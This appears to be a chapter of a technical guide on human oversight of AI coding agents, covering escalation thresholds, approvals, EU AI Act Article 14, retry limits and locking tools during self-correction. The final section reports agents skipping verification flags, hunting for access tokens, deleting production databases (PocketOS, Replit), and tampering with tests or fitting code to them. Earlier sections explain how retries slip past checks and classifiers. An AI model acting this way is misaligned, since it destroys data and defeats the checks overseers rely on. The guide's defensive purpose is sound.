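Controlled tests can measure those omissions, because the experimenter knows what information is missing. *HiL-Bench (Human-in-Loop Benchmark)* (2026) gives agents programming and database tasks with incomplete or ambiguous specifications. Its score is the harmonic mean of precision, the share of the agent's questions that are useful, and recall, the share of the obstacles it asks about (2 × precision × recall ÷ (precision + recall)). An agent therefore can't score well by asking about everything. If it covers all 10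 obstacles by asking 40 questions, it has perfect recall but 25% precision, and scores 40%.

None of the leading models in that test recovered more than a fraction of the performance it had with full information. In one recurring pattern, the agent was confident in a wrong belief and didn't notice that it was missing information, so it had no reason to ask for help. The billing agent, for example, might assume that customers who change plans get credit by the day, when the company's terms give credit by the month. It could then base both the repair and the tests on that assumption, see every test pass, and be confident in the result.

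DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju (2026) tested confidence more directly in *Act or Escalate?*. They gave eight language models decisions with a recorded human answer, such as whether a lender had approved a loan. Each model made a prediction and then chose whether to act on it or escalate. Each case included a note stating how accurate a simple statistical rule was for cases of that kind. By comparing cases, they could find the accuracy at which each model escalated half the time.

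That point varied widely between models. GPT-5-mini acted on half the cases at an accuracy of 53%, while GPT-5-nano, from the same family, did so only at 91%. For two models the estimate exceeded 100%, which means they would tend to escalate even when they were certain to be right. Model size did not predict the result. A company that replaces one model with another could therefore see its number of escalations rise or fall sharply, even if its instructions stay the same.

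The researchers then removed the note and used each model's escalation rate to infer its estimate of its own accuracy. The estimates were too high in 66% of 304 combinations of model and type of case. Averages hid some of the errors. GPT-5-mini's average estimate was 80%, close to its actual accuracy of 78%, but its estimates were as much as 38 points too low on some loan cases and 27 points too high on some comments that might be toxic.

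Errors of this size matter because the right threshold can be very high. DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju show that a perfectly calibrated agent minimises cost by escalating whenever its chance of being right is below

1 − (cost of escalating ÷ cost of an error)

These calculations assume that the person always resolves the case correctly. For the billing company, where a review costs $40 and an error costs $20,000, the threshold is 99.8%. An estimate that can be wrong by tens of percentage points cannot show whether the agent is above that threshold.

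Instructions and training help somewhat. When the researchers told GPT-5-mini that an error costs four times as much as an escalation and also let it reason for longer, it decided correctly whether to escalate 87.1% of the time, up from 64.7%. A small model that they trained on worked cost calculations got essentially every decision right when the note supplied the accuracy, but only about 84% without it. It had learned the arithmetic but still couldn't estimate how reliable its own predictions were. These were yes-or-no predictions by fairly small models, and a current coding agent may judge its own reliability better. The company would have to measure that for the model it uses.

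Asking too often is also a problem. *Asking What Matters* (2026), which examines unclear software tasks, warns that excess questions can waste the user's effort without improving the outcome, partly because they fill the agent's context with irrelevant material. *Knowing When to Stop* (2026) names two opposite errors in its experiments with coding agents. Over-persistence is continuing after the evidence shows that the agent cannot get past an obstacle, and premature handoff is giving up before the agent has enough evidence or while a repair is still possible.

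Measuring an agent's uncertainty without asking the agent does not fully solve the problem. In *From Uncertainty to Action*, Li, Duan and colleagues (2026) computed 14 measures of uncertainty from the probabilities that a model assigns to its own words. Given one failing run and one successful run, these measures together ranked the failing run as more uncertain up to 73% of the time, compared with 50% by chance.

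The measures were much worse at showing when to step in. The researchers replayed 1,864 runs, tried four kinds of automatic help at every step except the last, and let the agent finish each time, which produced about 82,000 alternative endings. No single measure reliably identified the step where help did the most good. Help at a random step also lowered the scores of runs that would have succeeded without it, though some of that drop may be ordinary variation, because a full score can't rise. A person who knows the billing rules might do better than these automatic helpers, but the results are evidence against calling someone in whenever an uncertainty score rises.

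The safest way to use an agent's confidence is to let it add stops but never remove them. In a rule from *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026), the agent escalates if its estimated chance of success is below a threshold, the action is irreversible, or the cost exceeds a set budget. Any one of these conditions is enough, so the billing agent must stop before sending 3,000 emails even when it is certain that they are correct. If it is unsure which customers the fault affected, it can also ask at step 2, when acting on the answer still takes little rework.

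### The case for and against approving every action

Some people would avoid this sorting by requiring approval for every action. That rule is easy to state and audit, and it does not depend on the designer's ratings, which may be wrong. It also leaves no doubt about who allowed an action.

Tang and colleagues defend a narrower version. After studying n8n, a platform for building automated workflows, they conclude that designers should treat a model's output as a draft and have a person make a decision before any external action. They found a human step before an external action in only 167 (2.8%) of 6,003 public workflows that use language models. In 26.5%, the model's output could reach the outside world directly, and in 41.8% it passed only through software logic. Among workflows with a detected route to an external action, the share with a human step is still only about 4%.

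These are shared templates, and companies may add approvals when they deploy them. The researchers also counted a human step only where the design contained explicit signs of one, so they may have missed some. Even so, approval seems unlikely to be the norm in this kind of automation.

Anthropic opposes requiring people to approve every action because it says this creates friction without necessarily making anyone safer. It points out that new users let Claude Code run without manual approval in about 20% of sessions, while those with around 750 sessions do so in more than 40%. Experienced users also interrupt more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for new users. Anthropic interprets this as a shift from approving each step to watching the work and stepping in when necessary.

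The pattern fits that interpretation but doesn't show that the new habit is as safe as the old one. Experienced users may interrupt more because they attempt harder tasks, as Anthropic acknowledges, and the number of interruptions doesn't measure how much harm they prevented. Anthropic also sells the agents in question. Software is unusually easy to test and review before release, so a habit that works for programmers may fail in fields like medicine or finance, where checking the work can take as much expertise as doing it.

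Tang and colleagues want approval for external actions, while Anthropic objects to requiring it for all actions, so they disagree less than they seem to. When the billing agent reads and edits files, it takes no external action and there is little to lose, which makes a strong case against requiring approval for those steps. Requiring approval for the mailing adds a few minutes to each repair, and the case for it is strong. Approving everything makes most sense in a pipeline that takes only a few actions a day, all of them serious.

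### What Article 14 of the EU AI Act requires

European Union law does not generally require a person to approve each action. Article 14 of the AI Act requires providers to design "high-risk" systems so that people can effectively oversee them while they are in use. The oversight must be in proportion to the risk, the system's autonomy and the context. The European Commission's *Article 14* page gives the current text.

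The people overseeing the system must be able to understand what it can and cannot do, watch for anomalies, and interpret its output correctly. They must be able to disregard, override or reverse that output, and to halt the system in a safe state with a stop button or similar means. The article also requires them to be able to remain aware of automation bias. A pipeline could meet these requirements with monitoring and an effective way to stop it, provided these suit the risk. An approval prompt that people answer by reflex would be poor evidence of effective oversight.

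The one explicit exception is remote biometric identification, such as recognising faces at a distance. Nobody may act on an identification until at least two competent people have separately confirmed it. This requirement may not apply in law enforcement, migration, border control or asylum if it is deemed disproportionate under EU or national law.

The high-risk category has two main parts. The first is a list of uses in Annex III of the Act, which includes AI in employment, education, credit assessment, law enforcement and critical infrastructure, according to the National Law Review. The second is AI in products already covered by EU safety law, such as medical devices and machinery. An agent that repairs subscription billing software probably belongs to neither. If the company used an agent to decide which customers may buy on credit, it would need to check much more carefully whether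 that use is high-risk.

An amendment that entered into force on 27 July 2026 postponed these duties. Under the amended *Article 113 entry into force and application*, Article 14 applies to the uses in Annex III from 2 December 2027, instead of 2 August 2026, and to AI in regulated products from 2 August 2028.

### The completed table for the billing pipeline

The database command and the mailing both become decision points. The command passes the cost test if the engineer catches at least a fifth of the faults. For the mailing, suppose 2% of batches contain a serious mistake that would cost $5,000. If the head of support catches 60% of these mistakes, reviewing a batch saves $60 on average and costs $20.

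The case for reviewing the agent's plans is less clear. Suppose a quarter of the plans would each lead to $200 of wasted work, the engineer catches half of those, and reading a plan takes her two minutes and costs $10. Each review then prevents an average of $25 of wasted work, which is more than it costs. Twelve plan reviews a day take 24 minutes and twelve database reviews take an hour, so she can do both in the 90 minutes she has. On a day with too many fault reports, the company should drop the plan reviews first, because a bad plan wastes work that the company can discard, while a bad database command changes what customers owe.

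| Action | Can the company fully undo it? | Does it reach outside the workspace? | Does the fault report authorise it? | Can a check judge it? | Who or what decides |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Read the fault report | Nothing to undo | No | Yes | No need | Rule: allow |
| 2. Write a plan | Yes | No | Yes | No | Engineer approves the plan |
| 3. Edit the code | Yes | No | Yes | Yes, by running the tests | Rule: allow edits to the agent's copy; classifier for other commands |
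| 4. Run the tests | Yes | No, if the test system is isolated | Yes | Yes | Rule: allow |
| 5. Propose the change | Yes | Only to colleagues | Yes | Mostly | Rule: allow after the tests and the held-out check pass |
| 6. Alter the database table | Only with a saved copy, and only for a time | Yes | Not clearly | In part | Engineer approves the command |
| 7. Deploy | In part | Yes | Yes | In part | Rule: release to 1 customer in 100; the engineer on duty can halt it |
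| 8. Email the customers | No | Yes | Not clearly | No | Head of support approves the mailing |
| Delete a table or send company data outside | No, or not reliably | Yes | No | No need | Rule: deny |

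## Setting a limit on retries

Nobody watches the billing agent while it edits and tests its code, so the retry limit determines how long it can go on before an engineer takes over. If the limit is too low, engineers spend time on faults the agent would have repaired on its next attempt. If it is too high, the company pays for attempts that seldom work and accepts more faulty repairs.

### Sorting failures before retrying

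A single counter for every kind of failure would be a mistake, because trying again helps with some failures and not with others.

| Failure | Example in the billing pipeline | Response |
|---|---|---|
| Temporary fault | The test server doesn't answer in time | Wait, then repeat the same operation |
| Malformed work | The edited file lacks a closing bracket | Return the error message and let the agent repair the file |
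| Wrong result | Customer 17 owes 42 dollars, but the code charges her 61 | Have the agent find the cause before it edits anything |
| Lasting obstacle | The source folder is read-only | Ask a person to restore access |
| Contradictory requirement | The fault report asks for credit by the day, the company's terms give it by the month | Ask a person which is right |

If the pipeline has the agent edit code after every failure, the agent may rewrite a correct repair because the test server was down. But rerunning unchanged code won't fix a wrong total, since the code produces the same total every time.

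Ordinary software can recognise most timeouts, syntax errors and refused writes from their error messages. Contradictions are harder to spot. They often show up as two tests that never pass together, and an agent could use up all its retries switching between fixing one and fixing the other.

Agents do not reliably tell which faults a retry can fix. *Knowing When to Stop* tested eight models on 102 repair tasks, with twelve kinds of fault planted in the working environment. Some faults cleared on a second try, while others needed outside help. In 98.6% of the runs that needed help, the agent had collected enough evidence to know it, typically after about eight of its 80 allowed steps. A third of the runs still continued until the steps ran out.

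The researchers then gave the agents a tool for handing the task to a person and told them that not finishing was acceptable. The share of runs that used up all their steps fell from 34.0% to 6.7%, though the agents made a few unnecessary hand-offs. One model, Qwen3-Coder-30B, hardly ever used the tool. The billing company should offer its agent such a tool, but the pipeline itself should also stop the run when it detects a lasting obstacle.

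### What repeated repair achieves

*How Many Tries Does It Take?* (Arimbur, 2026) recounts two early warnings about self-correction. In 2023, Huang and colleagues cautioned that language models cannot reliably correct their own reasoning without outside feedback. The same year, Olausson and colleagues found that repair helped GPT-4 substantially, but weaker models often failed to improve and sometimes got worse.

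The source of the feedback still matters with later models. In *FeedbackEval*, Dai, Liu and colleagues (2025) gave five models 572 faulty programs and one chance to repair each. The models repaired 57.9% when they saw the results of failed tests, 53.1% when they received only a fixed message that the code was wrong, and 48.8% when they received a review by another model that had not seen the correct solution. The review added no new facts, whereas the billing agent's failure messages include the correct totals.

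In *Is Three the Magic Number?*, Kiecker, Reichmann and colleagues (2026) measured how much each further round of repair adds. They ran four published repair tools and a simple chat loop, each with three low-cost models, for up to ten repairs per task. The tasks were writing code, writing tests and translating code between programming languages. In every system, the share of completed tasks rose steeply at first and then flattened. The first three or four repairs brought most of the gain, and repairs after the fifth to seventh added almost nothing.

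Gains from repeated repairs leveled off faster in some systems than in others. INTERVENOR, a tool that writes code, completed 6.7% more tasks after one repair, and no later repair added more than 2%. The chat loop more than tripled its completed tasks with the first repair, nearly doubled them again with the second, and still gained about 12% with each of the third and fourth. How quickly gains leveled off depended more on the tool than on the model, so a company can't copy a limit from another system just because both use the same model.

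One comparison in the study suggests that putting the tests in the first prompt can save a repair round. Kiecker and colleagues ran the same code-writing tool with and without them. The first repair increased the number of completed tasks by 4.6% when the prompt included the tests and almost tenfold when it didn't, mainly because it gave the model information that could have been there from the start. The billing company can avoid this wasted round by including an affected customer's invoice and the correct total in the agent's first instructions.

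Arimbur tested seven models on two sets of short Python problems, HumanEval (164 problems) and MBPP (257). After each failure, the model received the problem, its previous code and the error message, and could attempt up to four repairs in total. Every model improved, by 5 to 17 percentage points on HumanEval and 16 to 30 on MBPP. The first two repairs produced 76% to 95% of the total gain.

Logical errors were the hardest to repair. On HumanEval, the models eventually repaired about 77% of failures caused by an undefined name and 66% of syntax errors, but only 45% of those in which the program ran and gave a wrong answer. The model can see what to fix when a name is undefined, but a wrong answer shows only that there is a mistake somewhere in the logic. Prompting the model to work out the cause before editing helped. With such a prompt, two repairs raised the success rate of Llama 3.3 70B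 by 12.2 points, compared with 6.7 points for a prompt that only asked for a fix, although the model's starting scores also varied by three points between sessions.

These results are a rough guide to what the billing agent would achieve. The models are cheap or at least a year old, and stronger ones may need fewer repairs. The problems are mostly small and easy. Arimbur also used the same tests to give feedback and to decide success, so a repair that passed the tests without solving the problem counted as a success. Neither study repeated its runs enough to measure chance variation.

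The flattening does appear on more realistic work. Dai and colleagues tested Claude 3.5 Sonnet on 178 real faults from GitHub projects, giving it the results of failed tests. It had repaired 59.4% of the faults after one round, 66.3% after two and 68.6% after three.

### The chance that the next attempt works

Cumulative scores hide the number a designer needs, which is the chance that one more repair will work on a case that has failed so far. If S is the share of problems solved before a round and S′ the share solved after it, that chance is

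q = (S′ − S) ÷ (1 − S)

In Arimbur's study, Gemini 2.5 Flash solved 63.8% of the MBPP problems on the first attempt. Successive repairs raised this to 86.8%, 91.8%, 93.4% and 93.8%.

| Repair | Unsolved before it | Unsolved after it | Share of remaining failures repaired |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 36.2% | 13.2% | 64% |
| 2 | 13.2% | 8.2% | 38% |
| 3 | 8.2% | 6.6% | 20% |
| 4 | 6.6% | 6.2% | 6% |

The easy failures are repaired first, so each round starts with a harder set of problems, even though the model doesn't get worse at repairing. The last figure is very uncertain because only one of the 17 remaining problems was repaired, which is compatible with a true rate from less than 1% to about 29%.

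A simple stopping rule follows. Let H be the cost of handing the case to an engineer and c the cost of another attempt, including the delay. Another attempt is worth making if

q × H > c

Suppose an engineer's repair costs the billing company $100 and an attempt by the agent costs $3. These figures and the company's other figures below are illustrative. Even the agent's fourth repair attempt then seems worthwhile, because a 6% chance of saving $100 is worth $6. This calculation justifies many retries when computing is cheap, but it assumes that the check never accepts a faulty repair.

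### Why retries weaken a check

Suppose the tests accept 5% of faulty repairs. If the agent submits several faulty repairs and each has an independent 5% chance of passing, the chance that at least one gets through is

1 − 0.95ⁿ

where n is the number of faulty attempts. Three attempts give a chance of 14%, and ten give 40%. The tests haven't changed, but the loop ends at the first pass and keeps whatever passed.

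Real attempts are not independent. If the tests include no yearly customers, a repair that breaks yearly billing is as likely to pass on the first attempt as on the tenth. But the agent learns more from each failure message about what will pass the tests, which can make later faulty repairs more likely to pass. An agent can also write code that recognises the test cases, even on its first attempt.

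A late pass is also more suspect than an early one. If e is the share of faulty attempts that the check accepts, the share of passes that are false in a given round is

(1 − q) × e ÷ (q + (1 − q) × e)

With e at 5% and the repair rates above, about 3% of first-round passes would be false, 8% in the second round, 17% in the third and 44% in the fourth. By the fourth round, correct repairs are almost as rare as faulty ones that pass the tests. These estimates treat Arimbur's rates as rates of correct repair, although they count every repair that passed the tests. If 5% of faulty attempts also passed in that study, about 80% of the fourth-round passes would be false.

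*The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling* (2024) reports the same effect when a model makes repeated fresh attempts at programming problems. The share of false passes rose with the number of attempts. Once the researchers penalized each false pass, further attempts soon brought diminishing and then negative returns. Problems with poor tests caused most of the effect. *Mining or Synthesis?* (2026) uses the formula above for mathematical problems. It reports that people who re-examined accepted solutions found more false ones where the model had needed more attempts.

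Extra tests that were never part of a repair loop's feedback can show whether its gains extend beyond the tests used for feedback. In *Retrofitting Code Using LLMs to Support Exceptional Behavior*, Zhong, Zhang and colleagues (2026) removed the code that raises errors from 304 Java methods and asked models to restore it. For one model, four rounds of repair raised the share of methods that passed the developers' own tests by 10.1 percentage points, from 85.9% to 96.0%. The gain was only 3.2 points when the methods also had to pass additional tests generated from the original code.

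With both prompts, repaired methods passed the extra tests less often than methods that had passed on the first attempt. With one prompt, the rates were about a third and 88%, assuming the repair runs began from similar first attempts. With the other, plainer prompt, the gap was much smaller, at 73% against 87%. The extra tests may also check for behaviour that no developer would care about.

One method that the inspectors examined is an example of a false pass. The original code refused a video file if an embed code had already been set, even to an empty string. The model's version accepted the file when the embed code was an empty string, but it passed because the test set the code to the word "something". About a quarter of the passing code that the inspectors compared with the original behaved differently from it.

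False alarms also do damage, because a retry can break correct work. *Detection Is Not Enough* (2026) describes a detector that flagged 540 of a model's answers, 473 of them wrong and 67 correct. Retrying fixed 58 of the wrong answers and spoiled 50 of the correct ones, a net gain of eight. At those rates, retrying does more harm than good unless at least 86% of the flagged answers are wrong. In the billing pipeline, a test with an outdated expected total would do the same damage, because the agent would change correct code until it produced the outdated total.

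### A stopping rule that counts false passes

The cost of another attempt therefore includes the risk of a false pass. Let L be the extra loss when a faulty repair gets through, compared with handing the case to an engineer. The agent should try again if

q × H > c + (1 − q) × e × L

Suppose a faulty billing repair that passes the check costs the company $1,000 more than an engineer's repair. The table compares the expected saving from each attempt with its expected cost under two assumptions about the check.

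| Repair | Expected saving | Cost if 5% of faulty repairs pass | Cost if 1% pass |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | $64 | $21 | $7 |
| 2 | $38 | $34 | $9 |
| 3 | $20 | $43 | $11 |
| 4 | $6 | $50 | $12 |

The company should stop after two repairs with the weaker check and after three with the stronger one, a held-out check that catches four in five of the false passes. The fourth repair costs more than it saves with either check, although the simple rule allowed it.

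The rule accounts only for the next attempt. That is enough while the repair rate falls from round to round, because if the next attempt isn't worth making, later ones aren't either. The rule can be wrong when an attempt mainly gathers information, such as a run with extra logging that makes the following repair much more likely to work. The designer can allow for this by treating the logging run and the repair as one attempt.

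### Time, money and progress

A limit on attempts doesn't cap the time or money spent on each one. A single attempt could run for hours or start dozens of model calls in parallel, so the pipeline also needs limits on time and spending.

Records of normal runs show where to set the limits. The 80-step limit in *Knowing When to Stop* let 98.5% of runs finish when there was no fault or only a temporary one. If nearly all of the billing agent's successful repairs have taken less than 25 minutes, a 30-minute limit will rarely cut off a repair that would have succeeded.

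The pipeline can also measure progress between attempts. If two of the forty invoice totals are wrong before a repair and two are still wrong afterwards, the agent may be stuck. An increase is a stronger warning, because the repair has introduced a new fault.

On its own, lack of progress is weak evidence that further retries will fail. In one of Arimbur's cases, a model went from a wrong answer to an undefined-name error, back to wrong answers, and finally to a program that never finished. In another, a small model gave wrong answers three times in a row and then solved the problem. After two attempts without progress, changing the approach therefore makes more sense than giving up at once.

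### Continuing or starting afresh

One change of approach is to discard the failed code and start over. A fresh attempt is free of the mistaken idea behind the earlier repairs, but it also loses the error messages and whatever the agent learned about the code.

Arimbur compared up to four repairs with five independent attempts on HumanEval. With repair, two of the four models solved more problems and a third solved the same number. The smallest model did better with independent attempts, solving 79.9% of problems against 76.8% with repair. Repair used less text for every model, and less than half as much for the largest. However, the models ran with more randomness in the independent attempts, so the comparison doesn't isolate the value of the error messages.

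*Rethinking Self-Repair in Code-as-Policy Agents* (2026) compares guided repair with fresh attempts on 252 failures by agents that act by writing programs. Within five retries, guided repair recovered 85.3% of the failures and fresh attempts recovered 68.3%. But guidance written for a different type of failure recovered 86.1%, so general advice about the task may have helped more than an accurate diagnosis. The experiment was too small to show that the two kinds of guidance are equally good.

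*Continue or Restart?* (Srinivasan, Li and colleagues, 2026) used 147,002 recorded runs of coding agents to test whether unpromising attempts can be identified and stopped partway through. After 20,000 tokens (the word fragments that models read and write), several prediction methods ranked successful and failed attempts at the same task no better than chance. Some had seemed useful when the researchers pooled all the tasks, but only because they distinguished hard tasks from easy ones.

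The researchers then replayed the runs under a fixed token budget, replacing unpromising attempts with new ones. Letting the original attempt continue solved more tasks at lower average cost in 216 of 224 combinations of budget and stopping threshold. Restarting from nothing discards the exploration already done. Srinivasan and colleagues cite an earlier system that solved 66.6% of its tasks without interruptions, 66.8% with restarts from nothing, and 71.8% when the new attempt kept the old one's edits.

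For the billing company, this supports letting each attempt run until it reaches a check or a limit. If two repairs in a row leave as many totals wrong as before, the agent can try a new approach, but it should keep its notes on which files matter and which ideas have failed.

### Loops inside other loops

Retries multiply when several layers of software each have their own. Suppose the program that contacts the test server makes up to four attempts, the agent calls that program up to four times, and a scheduler starts the whole job up to four times. If the server stays down, it can receive

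4 × 4 × 4 = 64

requests for a single fault report. Each layer's limit looks modest, and the people who set them may never have compared them. The extra traffic can also slow the server's recovery.

Nested repair loops also weaken the check. If a scheduler restarts a failed repair job three times, and each run allows one first attempt and three repairs, the agent can submit 16 versions of the code. If the check accepts 5% of faulty work, the chance that it passes at least one of 16 independent faulty versions is 56%, compared with 19% for the four versions in a single run.

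The simplest remedy is to let only one layer retry each type of failure. The program that contacts the test server repeats timed-out requests, the agent repairs code, and the scheduler restarts a job only if the machine running it has crashed. The attempt count must survive the restart, or a crash would give the agent a new set of retries.

### What happens when the limit is reached

A limit can let the work through, pass the case to a person, or end the run.

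*Think Before You Act* (2026) presents JevAct, a decision gate that stops checking an agent's proposals after one or two rejections. Before an agent changes data, for example by cancelling a booking, the gate compares the proposed action with the company's policy. It returns a rejected proposal with an explanation. If the gate also rejects the revised proposal, the software executes the third one without checking it. When the agent wants to give up, the gate allows only one revision, so the software executes the second proposal unchecked.

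The designers chose this so that the gate can never block an agent indefinitely. Their concern is reasonable, because such gates make mistakes. In a trial on airline tasks, the check on whether an agent should give up flagged 26% of the hand-offs in runs that otherwise succeeded, and the designers switched it off for those tasks. The gate as a whole often helped. On simulated telephone support tasks, the share that Claude Opus 4.6 solved in all three runs rose from 39.5% to 80.7% with the gate.

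A wrong action in a simulation harms nobody, but in the billing pipeline the same rule would execute a database command after the check had rejected two versions of it. An agent could get past the check just by retrying. Letting unapproved work through is defensible only if the company can undo the action and a later check or person will examine it.

The pipeline should also record that such work reached the retry limit. *WeVisCut* (2026) describes a video-editing agent that, in one run, stops after two repairs and treats the current quality as passing. That may be fine for a draft that somebody will watch. But if the billing pipeline recorded "passed" instead of "limit reached", a later stage might deploy code that had failed its tests.

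Claude Code's auto mode hands the case to a person after three blocks in a row or twenty in a session. Before that, according to Anthropic, the agent receives the reason for each block and an instruction to look for a safer path without trying to get around the block. One false alarm therefore requires only one retry and doesn't end a long session.

Three blocks in a row suggest that the agent is stuck on one forbidden step, while the threshold of twenty blocks in total catches an agent that keeps returning to forbidden actions between harmless ones. False alarms alone should rarely trigger either threshold. At the classifier's false alarm rate of 0.4%, twenty false blocks would take an average of 5,000 acceptable actions. Three false blocks in a row would be extremely rare if they were independent, but they are more likely than that in practice because an agent often retries with a similar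 command.

The limit gives much weaker protection against a persistent agent. If the classifier misses 17% of overeager actions and each try is independent, an agent that tries such an action three times has a 43% chance of getting at least one through before anyone is alerted. The pipeline should therefore alert a person the first time it blocks a serious action, such as deleting a table.

Asking a person makes sense when someone with the right knowledge has time to find out what went wrong. A tired engineer who approves the fourth version without investigating why the first three failed adds little to the gate that rejected them.

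When Claude Code runs unattended, there is nobody to ask, so auto mode ends the process at the same thresholds. Stopping is the safest choice when the unfinished work can wait, such as repairs to a copy of the billing code. It is dangerous during an operation that must not stop halfway. If a run ended after correcting 1,500 of 3,000 stored invoices, the table would be worse than before. The company can avoid this by making the whole change a single database transaction, which takes effect completely or not at all.

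### Limits for the billing agent

The company has a held-out check, so it allows three repairs, as the stopping rule suggests.

| What goes wrong | Limit | What happens at the limit |
|---|---|---|
| A temporary fault | Three repetitions with growing waits, not counted as repairs | The run ends and the fault report returns to the queue |
| A syntax error or a wrong total in the ordinary tests | Three repairs in all, with a new approach if two in a row bring no progress | An engineer takes over |
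| A failure in the held-out check | No repairs | An engineer takes over |
| A lasting obstacle or a contradictory requirement | No repairs | A person restores access or decides what the rule should be |
| A repair that takes too long or costs too much | 30 minutes or $15 | An engineer takes over |
| Actions blocked by the classifier | Three in a row or twenty in total, but only one for a serious action | The engineer on duty decides; at night the run ends |

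The agent cannot retry after failing the held-out check because repeated attempts would turn the check into another ordinary test. Even if the agent learned only that its code had failed, it could keep submitting versions until one passed.

A repair that passes only in the third round gets an extra review before the pull request opens. If 1% of faulty repairs survive both checks, about 4% of the repairs that pass in the third round are faulty. A reviewer who catches 60% of these prevents an average loss of $24 per review, slightly more than the $20 cost of the review. Reviewing a first-round pass would prevent an average loss of about $3. The engineer should see how many attempts the agent needed, since that number is the reason for the review.

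At Gemini 2.5 Flash's rates, if the company received twelve fault reports a day, about one case a week would pass on the third repair and four would run out of repairs. Both numbers will probably be higher in practice, because faults in a real billing system are harder to fix than short Python problems. The company should start with a limit of three and replace Gemini's rates with its own after a few hundred repairs. It will need that many because few cases reach the third round. Even at twice Gemini's failure rates, only about 50 of 300 fault reports would reach a third repair, barely enough to tell a success rate of 20% from one of 10%.

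## Restricting tools during self-correction

The billing agent gets three repair attempts, and its tools determine what it can do during those attempts. The tools matter most just after a failed check, when the agent is still pursuing its goal and may have a tool that gets it past the check without solving the problem.

### What agents have done after a failure

Anthropic has published several cases adapted from its internal log of agents' misbehaviour. In one, a deployment command failed a preliminary check, and the agent reran the command with a flag that skips verification. In another, an agent got a login error partway through a task and, without asking anyone, began searching environment variables and configuration files for other access tokens. The agent mentioned earlier tried to publish a report on a public code-sharing site after its upload to an internal drive had failed.

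Anthropic attributes such actions to overeagerness, not hostility. They are hard to catch because they look like ordinary problem-solving. The cases illustrate what auto mode should block, so they don't show how often agents behave this way.

In April 2026, a coding agent deleted the production database of PocketOS, which makes software for car rental firms. In *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing*, PocketOS's founder, Crane, identified the agent as Cursor running Claude Opus 4.6 and reported that it had also deleted the backups. *Undoable volume deletes* (2026), a notice from the hosting company Railway, confirms that an agent deleted a production database with a long-lived token it had found on a developer's machine. The token gave access to a whole account.

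According to TechSpot's *AI coding agent running Claude wiped a startup's database*, the incident at PocketOS began with an error in staging, a practice copy of the system. The agent could reach the live data because the token it used also worked outside staging. Railway's programming interface deleted the storage volume without requiring confirmation, and the backups were on the same volume. Abdelwahab, writing for Railway, reports that the company has recovered the data and now allows 48 hours to undo a deletion made through that interface. A retry limit would not have protected PocketOS, because the deletion took a single call.

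In the Qwen Team's *The Verification Horizon* (2026), an automated review of a coding model's training runs found tampering with the tests in 3.7% of runs, tampering with the software that runs the tests in 8.3%, and code fitted to the visible tests in 30%. Runs with these shortcuts passed less often (47%, 41% and 52%, respectively) than the model's runs overall (60%). The shortcuts may not have caused the failures, since an agent that is already struggling has more reason to try one.

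### The rule for permissions during correction

A failed check narrows the agent's goal. The billing agent's original task was to stop double billing, but now it has to make the total for customer 17 come out at 42 dollars instead of 61. It can make the check pass by correcting the calculation, adding a line that returns 42 for customer 17, changing the expected total in the test, or disabling the test. Only correcting the calculation repairs the fault.

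Tool permissions can prevent the agent from changing or disabling the test, but not from adding the special line for customer 17, because that is an ordinary edit to a file the agent must be able to change. The pipeline needs other protections against code fitted to the tests.

During self-correction, an agent should have no broader permissions than the stage whose work failed, and it should be able to write only to the files that the failure concerns. Software outside the model should enforce both limits.

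People face the most pressure to widen an agent's permissions after a failure, when they want the job finished and may grant whatever the agent asks for. For example, the agent may report that it could find the fault faster with access to the live database. Granting this would give an agent that has just failed more power than it had before the failure. An engineer can instead copy the few records the agent needs into the test system.

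Enforcing restrictions outside the model matters even more after a failure, because an agent that treats verification as the obstacle may also reinterpret an instruction to leave it on.

Limiting which files the agent can edit is the hardest part to get right. The cause of a failed test may be far from where the symptom appeared, for example in a rounding function that several programs share. If the agent cannot edit that function, it may add a workaround to the billing code instead. The company can let the agent read everything but write only to the files named in the approved plan or the failure message. The pipeline then adds other billing files on request, while an engineer decides whether to add shared ones. This keeps the change small enough to review, but it protects the company less than the other two parts because the company can discard any edit to the agent's own copy.

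### What to lock

*Tests* need the clearest rule because agents change them often. Hora and Robbes (2026), in *Are Coding Agents Generating Over-Mocked Tests?*, examined 1.2 million changes that developers and agents made to 2,168 software projects in 2025. Agents added or changed test files in 23% of their 48,563 changes, compared with 13% for other contributors. Much of this test editing is probably good practice, since new code needs new tests. The study does not show how many of the edits followed a failure.

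The billing agent can therefore add tests but not alter existing ones. The tests it adds can also be weak. Hora and Robbes found that 36% of the agents' test changes added mocks, compared with 26% for others. A mock stands in for a real component, and a test that uses one is informative only if the mock behaves like that component. If the agent replaces the tax calculation with a mock that always returns the expected tax, the test will pass even when the real calculation is wrong. A failure in a test the agent wrote can be a further reason to reject its repair, but the agent's tests should never replace existing ones.

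*Checker settings* determine which tests run, how long they may take and how far a total may differ from the expected one. Changing the allowed difference from one cent to 20 dollars has the same effect as deleting the test for customer 17. The agent may run the tests any number of times for its own information, but the pipeline should produce the official result by running a fixed command on its own copy of the tests and settings.

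*Dependencies* are the outside software packages the code uses. A different version of a package can change how amounts are rounded, and an unknown package can contain anything. Auto mode lets the agent install dependencies already listed in the project's manifest. An agent that can edit the manifest could add a package and then install it, so the manifest should be read-only during correction.

*Credentials* should be inaccessible to the agent. The search for other tokens after a login error and the deletion at PocketOS both depended on tokens that an agent could read. Instead, the component that executes an approved action can hold the credentials for it. If a login fails, the agent should only be able to report the error.

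*Network access* lets an agent send data out and download untested code. During correction, the billing agent needs to reach only the test server.

The agent should work with a database that contains only made-up customers and is separate from the production database. NDTV quotes the chief executive of Replit, which sells a coding agent, as saying that an agent working in development deleted data from a production database in July 2025. Replit then began separating development and production databases automatically.

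The permission rules need protection too, since an agent that can edit them can remove every other restriction. Auto mode blocks the agent from changing its own permission settings, switching off logs, and installing login keys or scheduled jobs that would outlast the session. The billing company can store the rules and logs outside the agent's workspace, where general permission to edit project files does not apply.

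### Why an interpreter defeats a narrow list

A short list of permitted operations offers little protection if it includes running a general interpreter. Suppose the billing agent has no tool for changing tests but can run any Python script. A two-line script can open the test file and overwrite the expected total. The permission software allows the command because Python is on its list.

Most of the shell rules that Claude Code users had written by June 2026 were this broad. Five percent of active command-line users allowed any shell command, and another 43% allowed whole interpreters, which Anthropic considers essentially equivalent in practice. Auto mode suspends these rules while it is on, so the commands reach its classifier. Narrower rules, such as permission to run a code formatter, stay in force. Anthropic concedes that any list of dangerously broad rules will be incomplete.

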